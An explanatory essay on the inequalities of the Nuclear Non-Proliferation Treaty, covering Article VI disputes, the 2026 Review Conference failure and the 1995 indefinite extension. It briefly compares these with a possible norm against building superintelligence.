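# Unequal Rules for Strategic Technology: The Nuclear Bargain, Global South Objections and a Norm against Superintelligence

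## What makes the nuclear rules unequal?

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty classes five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, as nuclear-weapon states and does not forbid them to own the weapons. All the others have renounced nuclear weapons. In exchange, the members promise to negotiate on disarmament and to share the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

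Diplomats argued over the fairness of this arrangement during the treaty negotiations and still do. The dispute is most visible at the Review Conference, where members normally meet every five years to assess how the treaty is working. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

### The treaty, article by article

The NPT divides states into two classes by date. Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Nothing a state has done since then can change its class. India does not qualify because it first tested in 1974, while any of the five nuclear-weapon states would keep its status even if it scrapped its last warhead. Critics call the date arbitrary, according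 to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, an explainer by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. The date did have a practical logic, since it matched the list of states that had already tested when the drafters finished their work.

Articles I and II ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Article I bars the five from handing nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a state without such weapons to get them. It does not stop one of the five from helping another with a design. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.

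The two classes of state differ most visibly on inspections, which Article III covers. Each state without weapons must accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Exporters may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to such a state only under those checks. The five nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty, although they have voluntarily agreed to open some civil sites to inspectors. The IAEA's board has found six states in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The treaty has no provision for verifying disarmament, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Inspectors therefore do not check whether the five keep their promise on disarmament.

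Article IV contains the main benefit for states without nuclear weapons. It protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with Articles I and II. It also commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how, with special regard for developing areas. But plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for bombs, which Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA, has called the "Achilles' heel" of the system. Governments therefore disagree about how far the right goes. An opinion piece on Energy Central, an energy-industry site, reported that the American delegate told the 2026 conference there was no inalienable right to enrich uranium. Many developing states take nearly the opposite view, that restrictions on selling nuclear technology to a country violate the treaty once that country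 has accepted full inspections.

Article V also promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then imagined using for excavation, at a price that excluded research costs. Members now read the article in light of the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, so little of that promise remains. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament, and its meaning is the most bitterly disputed question about the treaty.

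These rules are very hard to change. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board. Any of the five can therefore block a change to the cutoff date that defines it as a nuclear-weapon state.

Leaving the treaty is easier, because Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain its decision to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members are the treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, 130 Iranian lawmakers invoked this clause and called for withdrawal (Tehran Times, *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*). Members of parliament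 were still debating withdrawal in November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

Article X also required the parties to decide by majority, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to continue it indefinitely.

### Members, outsiders and the Non-Aligned Movement

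Only four states have never joined the NPT: India, Pakistan and Israel, which have nuclear weapons, and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has none. The Arms Control Association explains in *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* that all four could join only as states without nuclear weapons, because of the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel would therefore have to disarm first.

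North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and has since carried out six nuclear tests. Other members still disagree about whether it has legally left, and the UN still lists its accession, according to Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, so counts of the membership vary between 190 and 191. In May 2026 North Korea's UN envoy declared that the treaty would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to Vanguard's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). The same article cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which found that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, with nearly 90 per cent held by the United States and Russia.

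Much of the criticism of the treaty comes from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 developing countries that negotiates as a bloc in nuclear forums. Uganda has chaired it since January 2024, according to the Ugandan newspaper New Vision (2026). The movement overlaps heavily with the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, but neither group has a single interest. India and Pakistan belong to the movement and have nuclear weapons. Its treaty members still urge every country outside the treaty, including these two, to accept the lower status and join as a state without nuclear weapons, "without any condition or further delay" (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia*, 2026).

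### A bargain whose terms are in dispute

Diplomats call the treaty's central exchange the "grand bargain". NTI summarises it in three parts, known as the "three pillars": states without nuclear weapons will not acquire them, states with them will pursue disarmament, and all states may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under safeguards. A 2011 debate hosted and summarised by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sets out the legal disagreement over whether the pillars carry equal weight (Carnegie 2011).

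Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argued from the treaty as a whole and its negotiating history that its pillars are linked and presumptively equal. Christopher Ford, then at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that non-proliferation is the legal and conceptual core, because the mandate for the negotiations gave priority to stopping the spread of weapons. They also read Article IV differently. Joyner argued that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, so the right to peaceful technology stops only where Articles I and II draw a clear line. Ford thought that Article IV could plausibly guarantee the benefits of nuclear technology without guaranteeing any particular technology that inspectors could not adequately safeguard.

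Before that debate, Ford had called the equal-pillars view "an intellectual muddle and historical error" in New Paradigms Forum's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far*, though he conceded that the Obama administration had embraced it. Hillary Clinton, as secretary of state, had told the 2010 Review Conference that Washington was working to uphold its end of "the basic bargain". Official language has mostly agreed with Joyner's view. According to a United Nations summary of their discussions, members stressed that the pillars have "equal intrinsic value", and the Non-Aligned Movement (2026) describes Article IV as an integral part of the grand bargain.

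The treaty's wording supports Ford more than the diplomatic language does. The treaty links some articles, requiring peaceful uses to conform with Articles I and II and inspections to respect Article IV. But no clause makes the ban in Article II depend on progress under Article VI, so states without nuclear weapons must forgo them whatever the five nuclear-weapon states do about their arsenals. Joyner's reading has support in the preamble, which commits the parties to seek disarmament, and in the review conferences, which exist to check that the parties are realising the preamble's purposes as well as the treaty's provisions.

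The two readings differ on whether a broken promise by one side loosens the duty of the other. Ford's reading implies that it does not, while Joyner's gives states without weapons at least a serious legal grievance. BASIC, a London think tank on nuclear policy, argues that the treaty's authority is eroding because governments increasingly treat its obligations as separable. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took a position between Ford's and Joyner's after the 2026 conference failed. She said that all legal obligations remain, but that the nuclear powers would be wrong to assume that others will keep theirs if the five neglect disarmament. Her warning is a political prediction, and it could be right even if Ford has the better legal argument.

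### Hierarchy, hypocrisy and lock-in

Objections to the nuclear order often combine complaints that have different remedies. All of them involve a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not a treaty backs it. The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons extends beyond the NPT. Other governments condemn North Korea's arsenal even though North Korea denies that the treaty binds it.

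Hierarchy means that the rules give some states rights that they deny to others. Article III is the clearest example. Even if every party kept all its promises, Brazil would still owe the IAEA full inspections and Russia would not. The Non-Aligned Movement proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states accept full-scope safeguards too. That would remove one inequality without reducing their arsenals.

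A state is hypocritical when it demands that others follow a rule while breaking it, or while breaking the promise it gave in exchange. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, made this charge at the 2026 conference. Its ambassador, Xolisa Mabhongo, said that by modernising their arsenals the five contradict their commitment to negotiate in good faith, according to South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, in *International Relations and Cooporation participates in 11th Review Conference* (2026). If the five had never promised to pursue disarmament, their new missiles would be an openly unequal privilege, which others could resent but could hardly call hypocritical.

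Lock-in happens when rules preserve the existing gap between leaders and followers by stopping the followers from catching up. It can happen even when the rules treat everyone alike. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have required all nations, including the United States, to surrender the technology to an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The plan was equal on paper, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to research that Sophia Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The suspicion is understandable, because the Soviets would have had to stop before they had built a bomb, when the Americans already knew how to build one.

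### Superintelligence and the nuclear comparison

Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, whereas artificial general intelligence usually means AI at about the human level. No state or company has yet built superintelligence. A bid for superintelligence is a deliberate attempt to build it, especially before others do, and rivals are alarmed largely by the prospect of someone else getting there first. The owner of a system that could outthink every human strategist, scientist and programmer might gain a lasting advantage, or might lose control of it at everyone's expense. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would deter unilateral bids because each could attack the others' critical AI infrastructure. A norm against bids would instead seek restraint through a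 general expectation that nobody makes the attempt.

People compare AI to nuclear weapons because the history looks familiar. Between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first test in 1945, scientists could see a dangerous technology coming, and some tried to slow it. Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record. They find that both technologies combine great benefits with great harm and involve intense rivalry between powers. They also find large differences. AI is a general-purpose technology, it consists largely of software that inspectors would struggle to detect, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz argues that a comparison can be instructive even where it fails, and for questions of fairness the most instructive difference may be timing. The NPT's drafters wrote their rules after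 five states had the bomb, while a norm against superintelligence could come before anyone has it and so could forbid the same thing to everybody. But the Baruch Plan also offered the same rule to everybody, and some states and companies are already far ahead in AI. Would a norm against building superintelligence look like the NPT to those it binds?

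## What does Article VI require, and have the nuclear powers done it?

Article VI is a single sentence that commits "each of the Parties" to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards three goals: a halt to the arms race "at an early date", the elimination of nuclear weapons, and a wider treaty on "general and complete disarmament" with strict international checks. No other article deals with disarmament, so almost every accusation that the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their side of the bargain depends on how one reads that sentence.

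### The wording

"Each of the Parties" puts the duty on Fiji as well as France. Ford stresses this in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007), written while he was a State Department official responsible for non-proliferation. If the United States is in breach, he argues, so are most other members, because few of them have tried to negotiate general disarmament either. He is right about the scope of the duty, but this helps the five less than it might seem, because only states with nuclear weapons can negotiate them away. Ford concedes that there would be little use in making states without them negotiate nuclear disarmament with one another.

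Article VI says that states must "pursue" negotiations rather than "conclude" them, and the dispute over the article is largely about that choice of verb. "Good faith" also requires a state to want the talks to succeed, so a government that attends only to stall is in breach. Such a breach is hard to prove because, as Ford remarks, no country would admit to negotiating in bad faith, and outsiders have to infer its intentions from what it does.

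In Article VI, "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race. The article sets no deadline for nuclear disarmament, although members expected progress as security conditions allowed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarmament*.

General and complete disarmament means giving up conventional forces too, except those a state needs to keep order at home. If nuclear disarmament had to wait for that, the five could keep their weapons more or less for ever. Ford finds support for the link in the preamble, which describes the elimination of nuclear arsenals as happening "pursuant to" a treaty on general disarmament, and concludes that the five need not reach zero before then. But Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and the general treaty as separate subjects for negotiation, and another passage of the preamble, on taking effective measures "in the direction of nuclear disarmament",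 contains no such condition. Even if the link excuses a state for not having reached zero, it does not excuse one that has stopped negotiating.

### How the superpowers kept the details out

The nuclear powers' first drafts of the treaty contained nothing on disarmament. Even a hostile review of Joyner's book, published by the Arms Control Association, accepts that Articles IV and VI were added only after states without nuclear weapons had joined the negotiations.

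In 1965 India, Sweden and others urged the UN's Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee to tie non-proliferation to concrete disarmament measures. American and Soviet negotiators refused, arguing that a formal link would put both aims at risk. The Soviet ambassador warned against making a treaty "dependent on the solution of a whole series of other complex problems".

The committee's eight non-aligned members then settled on a softer formula. Their joint memorandum of September 1965 asked that the treaty be "coupled with or followed by tangible steps" to halt the arms race and reduce stockpiles. That November the UN General Assembly adopted principles for the treaty in resolution 2028, which called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and a step towards disarmament. Critics of the nuclear powers still judge the NPT by this resolution. Ford instead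 points to a statement that year by India's ambassador, V.C. Trivedi, who explained that the eight were not asking for disarmament as part of the treaty itself. India and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) did push for binding cuts, but the rest of the group did not support them.

In 1967 Canada suggested a compromise in which the nuclear powers would declare their intention to begin nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union put similar language in the preamble of their new draft. Most of the non-nuclear members thought a preamble was too weak, so Mexico proposed an article under which the parties would "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific objectives. The superpowers used Mexico's phrase but left out the list. Negotiators agreed on the present text on 11 March 1968, after a slight change of wording.

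Instead of fixed steps, the United States offered a review of the treaty after some years, at which members could complain if disarmament had stalled. The negotiating record therefore supports Ford's claim that Article VI contains no specific measures. It also shows why states without nuclear weapons care so much about Review Conferences, which they received in place of such measures.

### A duty to try, or a duty to succeed?

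In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of their answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen judges, including nationals of all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that there is an obligation to "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion negotiations leading to ..." (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, 1996). The Court called this a twofold obligation, to pursue negotiations and to conclude them, and its wording does not mention general disarmament.

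Ford thinks the Court got this wrong, and several of his objections concern procedure. Advisory opinions do not bind states. The General Assembly had asked about the threat and use of nuclear weapons, not Article VI, so the passage is a dictum, a remark on a matter not before the court. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, called it a dictum, although he voted for the paragraph.

Ford's textual argument is stronger. In Articles I to III the drafters wrote that states "undertake not to" do certain things and that safeguards "shall be" applied, so they knew how to impose a definite duty. In Article VI they wrote only that states would pursue negotiations. The American negotiator Gerard Smith explained at the time that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement", since nobody could predict how talks would end. Ford also argues that an agreement needs at least two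 willing parties, so on the Court's reading a state that negotiates honestly with a stubborn rival would be in breach because of its rival's conduct.

That last argument is stronger for one state than for all five. Ford allows that the members might "somehow collectively" be in violation for failing to make progress, and a duty on the group to succeed is not absurd. He also admits that his own reading has the awkward result that a state would comply if it sincerely sought talks while racing to build more weapons, but technically might not if it ended the race without seeking talks.

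*The Origin and Interpretation of Article VI* (2008), a reply to Ford, grants that many of his arguments are sound if the article is read as a clause in a contract. But it prefers to read the article as part of a political bargain, which depends on what the non-nuclear states understood they were getting. This difference may explain why the legal debate has changed few minds. Ford is more convincing on the words "pursue" and "conclude", but even his minimal reading obliges each of the five nuclear-weapon states to make an honest effort to start disarmament talks rather than wait for better times.

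### The Marshall Islands go to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific state where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states to seek a binding ruling. It argued that the four not bound by the treaty had the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through general practice.

Six of the nine cases stopped at once because the Court can hear a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had made declarations accepting it. The other six states had to consent for their cases to proceed, and they did not, according to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

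On 5 October 2016 the Court rejected the three remaining cases as well. The judges split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it (Associated Press, 2016). The majority held that the two countries had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed its case, because it had not made its complaint against Britain clear enough beforehand. The Court therefore did not rule on whether Britain had broken Article VI.

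Several judges thought this far too strict. In a dissenting opinion, one member of the Court argued that a dispute can take shape during the proceedings and that the evidence showed one forming before the case began. The law scholar Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez wrote in *The International Law Gaze* that the Court had "bowed to nuclear weapons States". The ruling did not decide whether any particular state had complied with Article VI, and no court ever has. The 1996 opinion remains the Court's only pronouncement on the article.

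### The thirteen steps and the 2010 action plan

Article VI had no judge to apply it, so the treaty's members tried to define compliance themselves. At the 2000 Review Conference they agreed on thirteen "practical steps" to implement the article, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the five nuclear powers in the treaty to eliminate their arsenals. The steps also called for a test ban and an end to the production of bomb material. Two others concerned the United States and Russia, which were to bring into force START II, a 1993 treaty to cut long-range weapons, and preserve the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

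Both US-Russian items soon failed. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which never took effect. The test-ban treaty is still not in force, and negotiations on bomb material have not begun.

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who has attended many of these conferences, calls the 2000 undertaking a solemn legal commitment in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), but Ford argues that the steps were not binding. Under the law of treaties, members can settle what a treaty means by a later agreement on its interpretation, and Ford accepts that the 2000 conference could have done this. Instead, it listed measures in a report, in language he considers merely aspirational. That seems right as a matter of form. But Ford also accepts that work on the steps is evidence of good faith, so dropping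 them without replacing them should be some evidence against it.

The 2010 conference produced a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. The five promised to speed up progress on the steps agreed in 2000 and to report in 2014 on what they had done. The United States and Russia promised to bring into force New START, the treaty they had just signed to limit long-range weapons, and did so in 2011. The five also submitted their reports. But the plan set no numbers or dates for further cuts, and the two countries never concluded the follow-up treaty that it encouraged them to discuss. The plan remains the last substantive document that a Review Conference has agreed.

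### What has happened to the arsenals

The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell by about 83 per cent, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,187 at the beginning of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). Most of the fall happened in the 1990s.

The total number of warheads is now a poor guide to what governments are doing because it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States each have more than 1,000 of these, and their slow destruction is the only reason the total still falls. The usable stockpile is growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts it at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.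 Part of that rise comes from a new estimate of Russia's forces, not from new weapons. The same analysts produce both counts, so the agreement between them is not an independent check. China's growth is clearer, from about 600 warheads to 620 in a year.

The five nuclear-weapon states hold about 95 per cent of the usable warheads:

| State | Usable stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Current direction |
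|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly growing |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Shrinking slowly |
| China | 620 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable, but the president ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | Ceiling raised from 225 to 260 in 2021 |

All five are also replacing their missiles, submarines or aircraft. The United States is building a new land-based missile, the Sentinel, which is at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original cost. Because of the delay, the missiles it is meant to replace will stay in service until at least 2050. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years behind schedule. These delays slow the build-up, but governments that expected to disarm would be unlikely to buy weapons meant to last for decades.

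New START expired in February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, as Exchange Monitor reported. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the two governments did not agree on a successor. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Outsiders also have less official data, because the treaty's declarations have ended and Britain and France have stopped publishing the size of their stockpiles.

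### The defence, and the answer to it

The United States has usually defended its record by pointing to cuts in nuclear weapons. Ford's 2007 article compares the record with the Cold War, when American planners estimated that carrying out their 1961 war plan in full would kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China. He considers the record excellent. It was good, and the cuts of the 1990s are the best evidence that two of the five nuclear powers took Article VI seriously, but those cuts don't show whether they have done so since.

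The nuclear powers now put more weight on security conditions. The treaty's preamble gives them some support, because it describes easing international tension as a way to make disarmament possible. At the 2026 conference Britain pointed to Russian aggression, and France called deterrence a cornerstone of stability. The Non-Aligned Movement replies, in Rauf's summary, that its members gave up nuclear weapons without waiting until they felt safe, and that the treaty never made the five's duty conditional on feeling safe either. Brazil's delegate added that most countries will remain insecure as long as a few base their security on nuclear weapons. The five have also caused some of the tension themselves, and a state that invades its neighbour cannot convincingly cite the resulting mistrust as its reason for keeping its warheads.

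The nuclear powers also blame one another. Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state, told the 2026 conference that all five have duties under Article VI, and that Washington had therefore proposed talks among them. Sun Xiaobo, China's head of disarmament, replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities on to others. Russia's arsenal is in fact larger. The size of China's arsenal does support its case. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). But Article VI has no exemption for smaller arsenals, and China's is the fastest-growing. Moscow had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, but Washington did not accept. In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister,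 Sergei Ryabkov, rejected the American proposal for talks, saying that the conditions for them were lacking, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

So Washington and Moscow can each point to an offer they made and a refusal by another state. On the Court's reading, the five nuclear powers have plainly not complied with Article VI. On Ford's reading, the United States and Russia could claim compliance while they were negotiating START and New START, but their case has weakened considerably since. Britain, France and China have never negotiated a limit on their own warheads, though Britain and France made large unilateral cuts, which Ford would count in their favour.

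### The 2026 Review Conference

The 2015 conference failed in a dispute over the Middle East. The August 2022 conference failed because Russia alone objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops were occupying. When members met again in New York on 27 April 2026, the conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, tried to avoid a third failure by circulating a first draft early, on 5 May, to give delegations more time to bargain.

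That draft was 13 pages long. The fifth and last, which he issued around midnight before the final day, had eight. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, describe the five as working together to strip out specific commitments even while they quarrelled over whose arsenal was the problem. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account. Both organisations favour arms control, and delegations did much of the bargaining in private, but a comparison of the drafts by the United Nations confirms what disappeared:

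- the urgency of nuclear disarmament, and criticism of modernising and expanding arsenals
- the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not allow the five to keep their weapons indefinitely
- references to no first use, meaning a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and to a successor to New START
- stronger wording on legally binding promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons

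Smaller edits also weakened the text. Members would now "recall" the commitments of 2000 and 2010 instead of reaffirming them. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026), an earlier draft called for the five to present their national reports in open session in every review cycle, but the last draft called only for a private session in the next cycle. Viet also removed paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, apparently to satisfy Russia. Most members, however, insisted on keeping support for the test-ban treaty, despite American opposition.

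The most telling deletion was the call on the five nuclear powers to begin disarmament negotiations urgently, which was replaced by an appeal for "constructive dialogue" that might "facilitate future arms control discussions". Ford's narrow reading requires a state to seek negotiations in good faith, and the five appear to have resisted even a non-binding request to do so.

Even this text did not pass. Paragraph 15, which Viet left in brackets as unsettled, contained the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, but Iran refused and objected that Viet had dropped earlier language about the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On the afternoon of 22 May, Viet announced that there was no agreement and did not put the draft to the conference, where one side would have had to block it in public. The American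 delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the text and accused Iran of holding the members hostage. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving the review process separately. Japan supported the proposal, but it failed because Russia, China and Iran did not.

Iran was the immediate cause, but few delegations seem to have regretted losing the document. Elbahtimy, who was in the hall, found widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters because the text had become so weak. Ireland spoke for the New Agenda Coalition, which also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa and has pressed for disarmament since the 1990s. The coalition said it had expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States", given how much many other states had shown.

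The state of the world does not fully explain the failure. Chatham House points to 1985, when arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, yet Washington and Moscow put their differences aside and the Review Conference reached consensus. The conference had never before failed three times in a row. Viet told reporters that a third failure was "disastrous for this regime", and the members will not hold another Review Conference until 2031.

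## What was promised in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, and what was delivered?

The NPT came up for renewal in 1995 because the negotiators of the 1960s could not agree to make it permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a treaty with no end date. Italy, Switzerland and West Germany objected, and a Swiss memorandum of 1967 argued that states without nuclear weapons could not accept "tying their hands indefinitely" unless the nuclear powers were moving towards disarmament. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) describes Article X as the compromise. The treaty would run for 25 years, and states without weapons could then bargain over its renewal.

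The decision on renewal needed a majority of all 178 parties, including any that did not attend, which meant 90 votes. Only 84 of the 140 parties had attended the 1990 Review Conference, so supporters of a permanent treaty had to raise attendance as well as persuade states to vote for it. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed meeting in New York instead of Geneva, because more small states have diplomatic missions there. 175 parties came.

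### What each option left to bargain with

Delegations discussed several ways of extending the treaty, which differed mainly in when members would next decide its future:

| Option | Main supporters | Next decision | Pressure left to states without weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with nothing attached | Canada and more than 100 co-sponsors | None | Criticism at Review Conferences, or withdrawal |
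| Permanent, with a list of disarmament measures | Mexico | None | The same, with agreed goals to cite |
| 25-year periods that renew automatically | Indonesia and ten other non-aligned states | 2020 | A majority could vote to stop renewal |
| Fixed periods that each need a vote to begin | South African officials, early in 1995 | 2010, if periods lasted 15 years | A majority could withhold its votes |
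| One fixed period | Nigeria, at first | None | The treaty would end on a known date |

Malaysia, a sponsor of the 25-year plan, told the conference that the plan would in effect have made the treaty indefinite while keeping a legal basis for judging the nuclear powers. This was a fair description of a modest plan. To carry out their threat in 2020, more than half of the members would have had to end a treaty that also protected them from one another. A rule requiring a fresh vote for each period would have given them more power, because they could have let the treaty lapse by doing nothing, but it would also have made an accidental lapse more likely.

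The United States tried to ensure that its opponents would gain nothing from a deadlock. Thomas Graham, who later ran the American campaign for extension, had argued in 1989 that the treaty would continue if the conference reached no decision. Article X does not settle the point, and no one tested his reading. But a government thinking of blocking an agreement had to expect that Washington would treat the treaty as still in force.

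Most of the leading non-aligned states opposed permanence, but they also weakened their own position by disagreeing about what to propose instead. The movement tried to agree on 25-year extension periods at a meeting in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, when the conference was in its second week. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, judge that the idea might have won wider support if the movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier. At Bandung, South Africa and Benin argued for permanence, and the ministers left without a common position.

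### How the package came together

American officials had spent more than a year lobbying governments. Craig and colleagues report that President Clinton sent "tough messages" to Egypt and Mexico, and that Secretary of State Warren Christopher drew attention to the American-led rescue of Mexico's economy just before the conference. The US Department of Energy, which builds American nuclear weapons, paid to fly in a delegate from Palau. Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, resigned in the last week when his government dropped its opposition, and he blamed outside pressure.

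Some participants have since confirmed part of this. *Extending the NPT* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) contains the discussions from a 2018 meeting in Rotterdam, where diplomats who had worked on the extension compared their memories with documents from the time. They concluded that the White House had asked Mexico's leader to silence his country's chief delegate and Venezuela's leader to remove his.

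South Africa supplied most of the substance of the deal. Its deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, met officials in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April to settle the country's position. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026), who was the foreign ministry's desk officer for the treaty in 1995, recalls that Mbeki insisted the treaty was too important to risk. Mbeki proposed supporting permanence and a set of principles that would carry moral weight without endangering the treaty. Du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen worked overnight on those principles and on ideas for improving reviews of the treaty.

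Others remember the origin of the principles differently. At Rotterdam the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky traced them to his conversations with Goosen, the first at a pool table in an English manor house. Abdul Minty, who advised Nzo, answered that the diplomats had no authority for such talks and that the principles came from a debate within the South African government. Goosen may well have carried ideas between the talks and that debate. South Africa's backing mattered more than who originated the principles, because non-aligned governments found it hard to oppose Nelson Mandela's new democracy, which had joined their movement only the year before.

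Nzo presented the proposal on 19 April, and the conference president, the Sri Lankan ambassador Jayantha Dhanapala, took it up at once. He gathered delegates from about 25 countries in private consultations, including the five nuclear-weapon states and the main non-aligned critics. In *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), he explains that he wanted to avoid a divided vote, which he feared would show a lack of confidence in the treaty. The nuclear powers were ready to vote if necessary, but delegates had not agreed whether the ballot should be open or secret. The non-aligned states wanted it secret because they worried about pressure.

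On 5 May Canada, Mexico and Indonesia submitted rival drafts. Canada's already had more sponsors than the 90 votes it needed, and Dhanapala concentrated on what should accompany a permanent extension. His own draft stated that the treaty would continue indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. This wording allowed opponents to accept that a majority existed without endorsing the decision.

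Egypt saw an opportunity in his wish to avoid a vote. It had told Washington in 1994 that it would not support a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the treaty, and Israel had taken none. On 9 May, 14 Arab states introduced a resolution that named Israel and its uninspected nuclear facilities. The United States refused to single out Israel, and Egypt threatened to call a vote. After talks that went as high as Clinton, who was in Moscow, negotiators removed Israel's name. Egypt would not sponsor the weaker text, so the United States, Russia and Britain did, as the depositaries that keep the treaty's official copies. Russia and Britain agreed to sponsor the resolution before they had seen it, according to the Rotterdam participants.

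Dhanapala opened the final session on the extension shortly after noon on 11 May and asked for objections to the three decisions. Hearing none, he declared them adopted, then did the same with the Middle East resolution. Malaysia, Nigeria, Egypt and Syria had not forced a vote, but their speeches afterwards, recorded in the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), show how thin the agreement was. Malaysia's ambassador said that the extension "does not have the consensus of the Conference" and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Nigeria recorded its "inability to support" permanence, and Egypt and Syria also refused to endorse it as long as Israel stayed outside the treaty.

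### Permanence with accountability

The members adopted four documents as a package:

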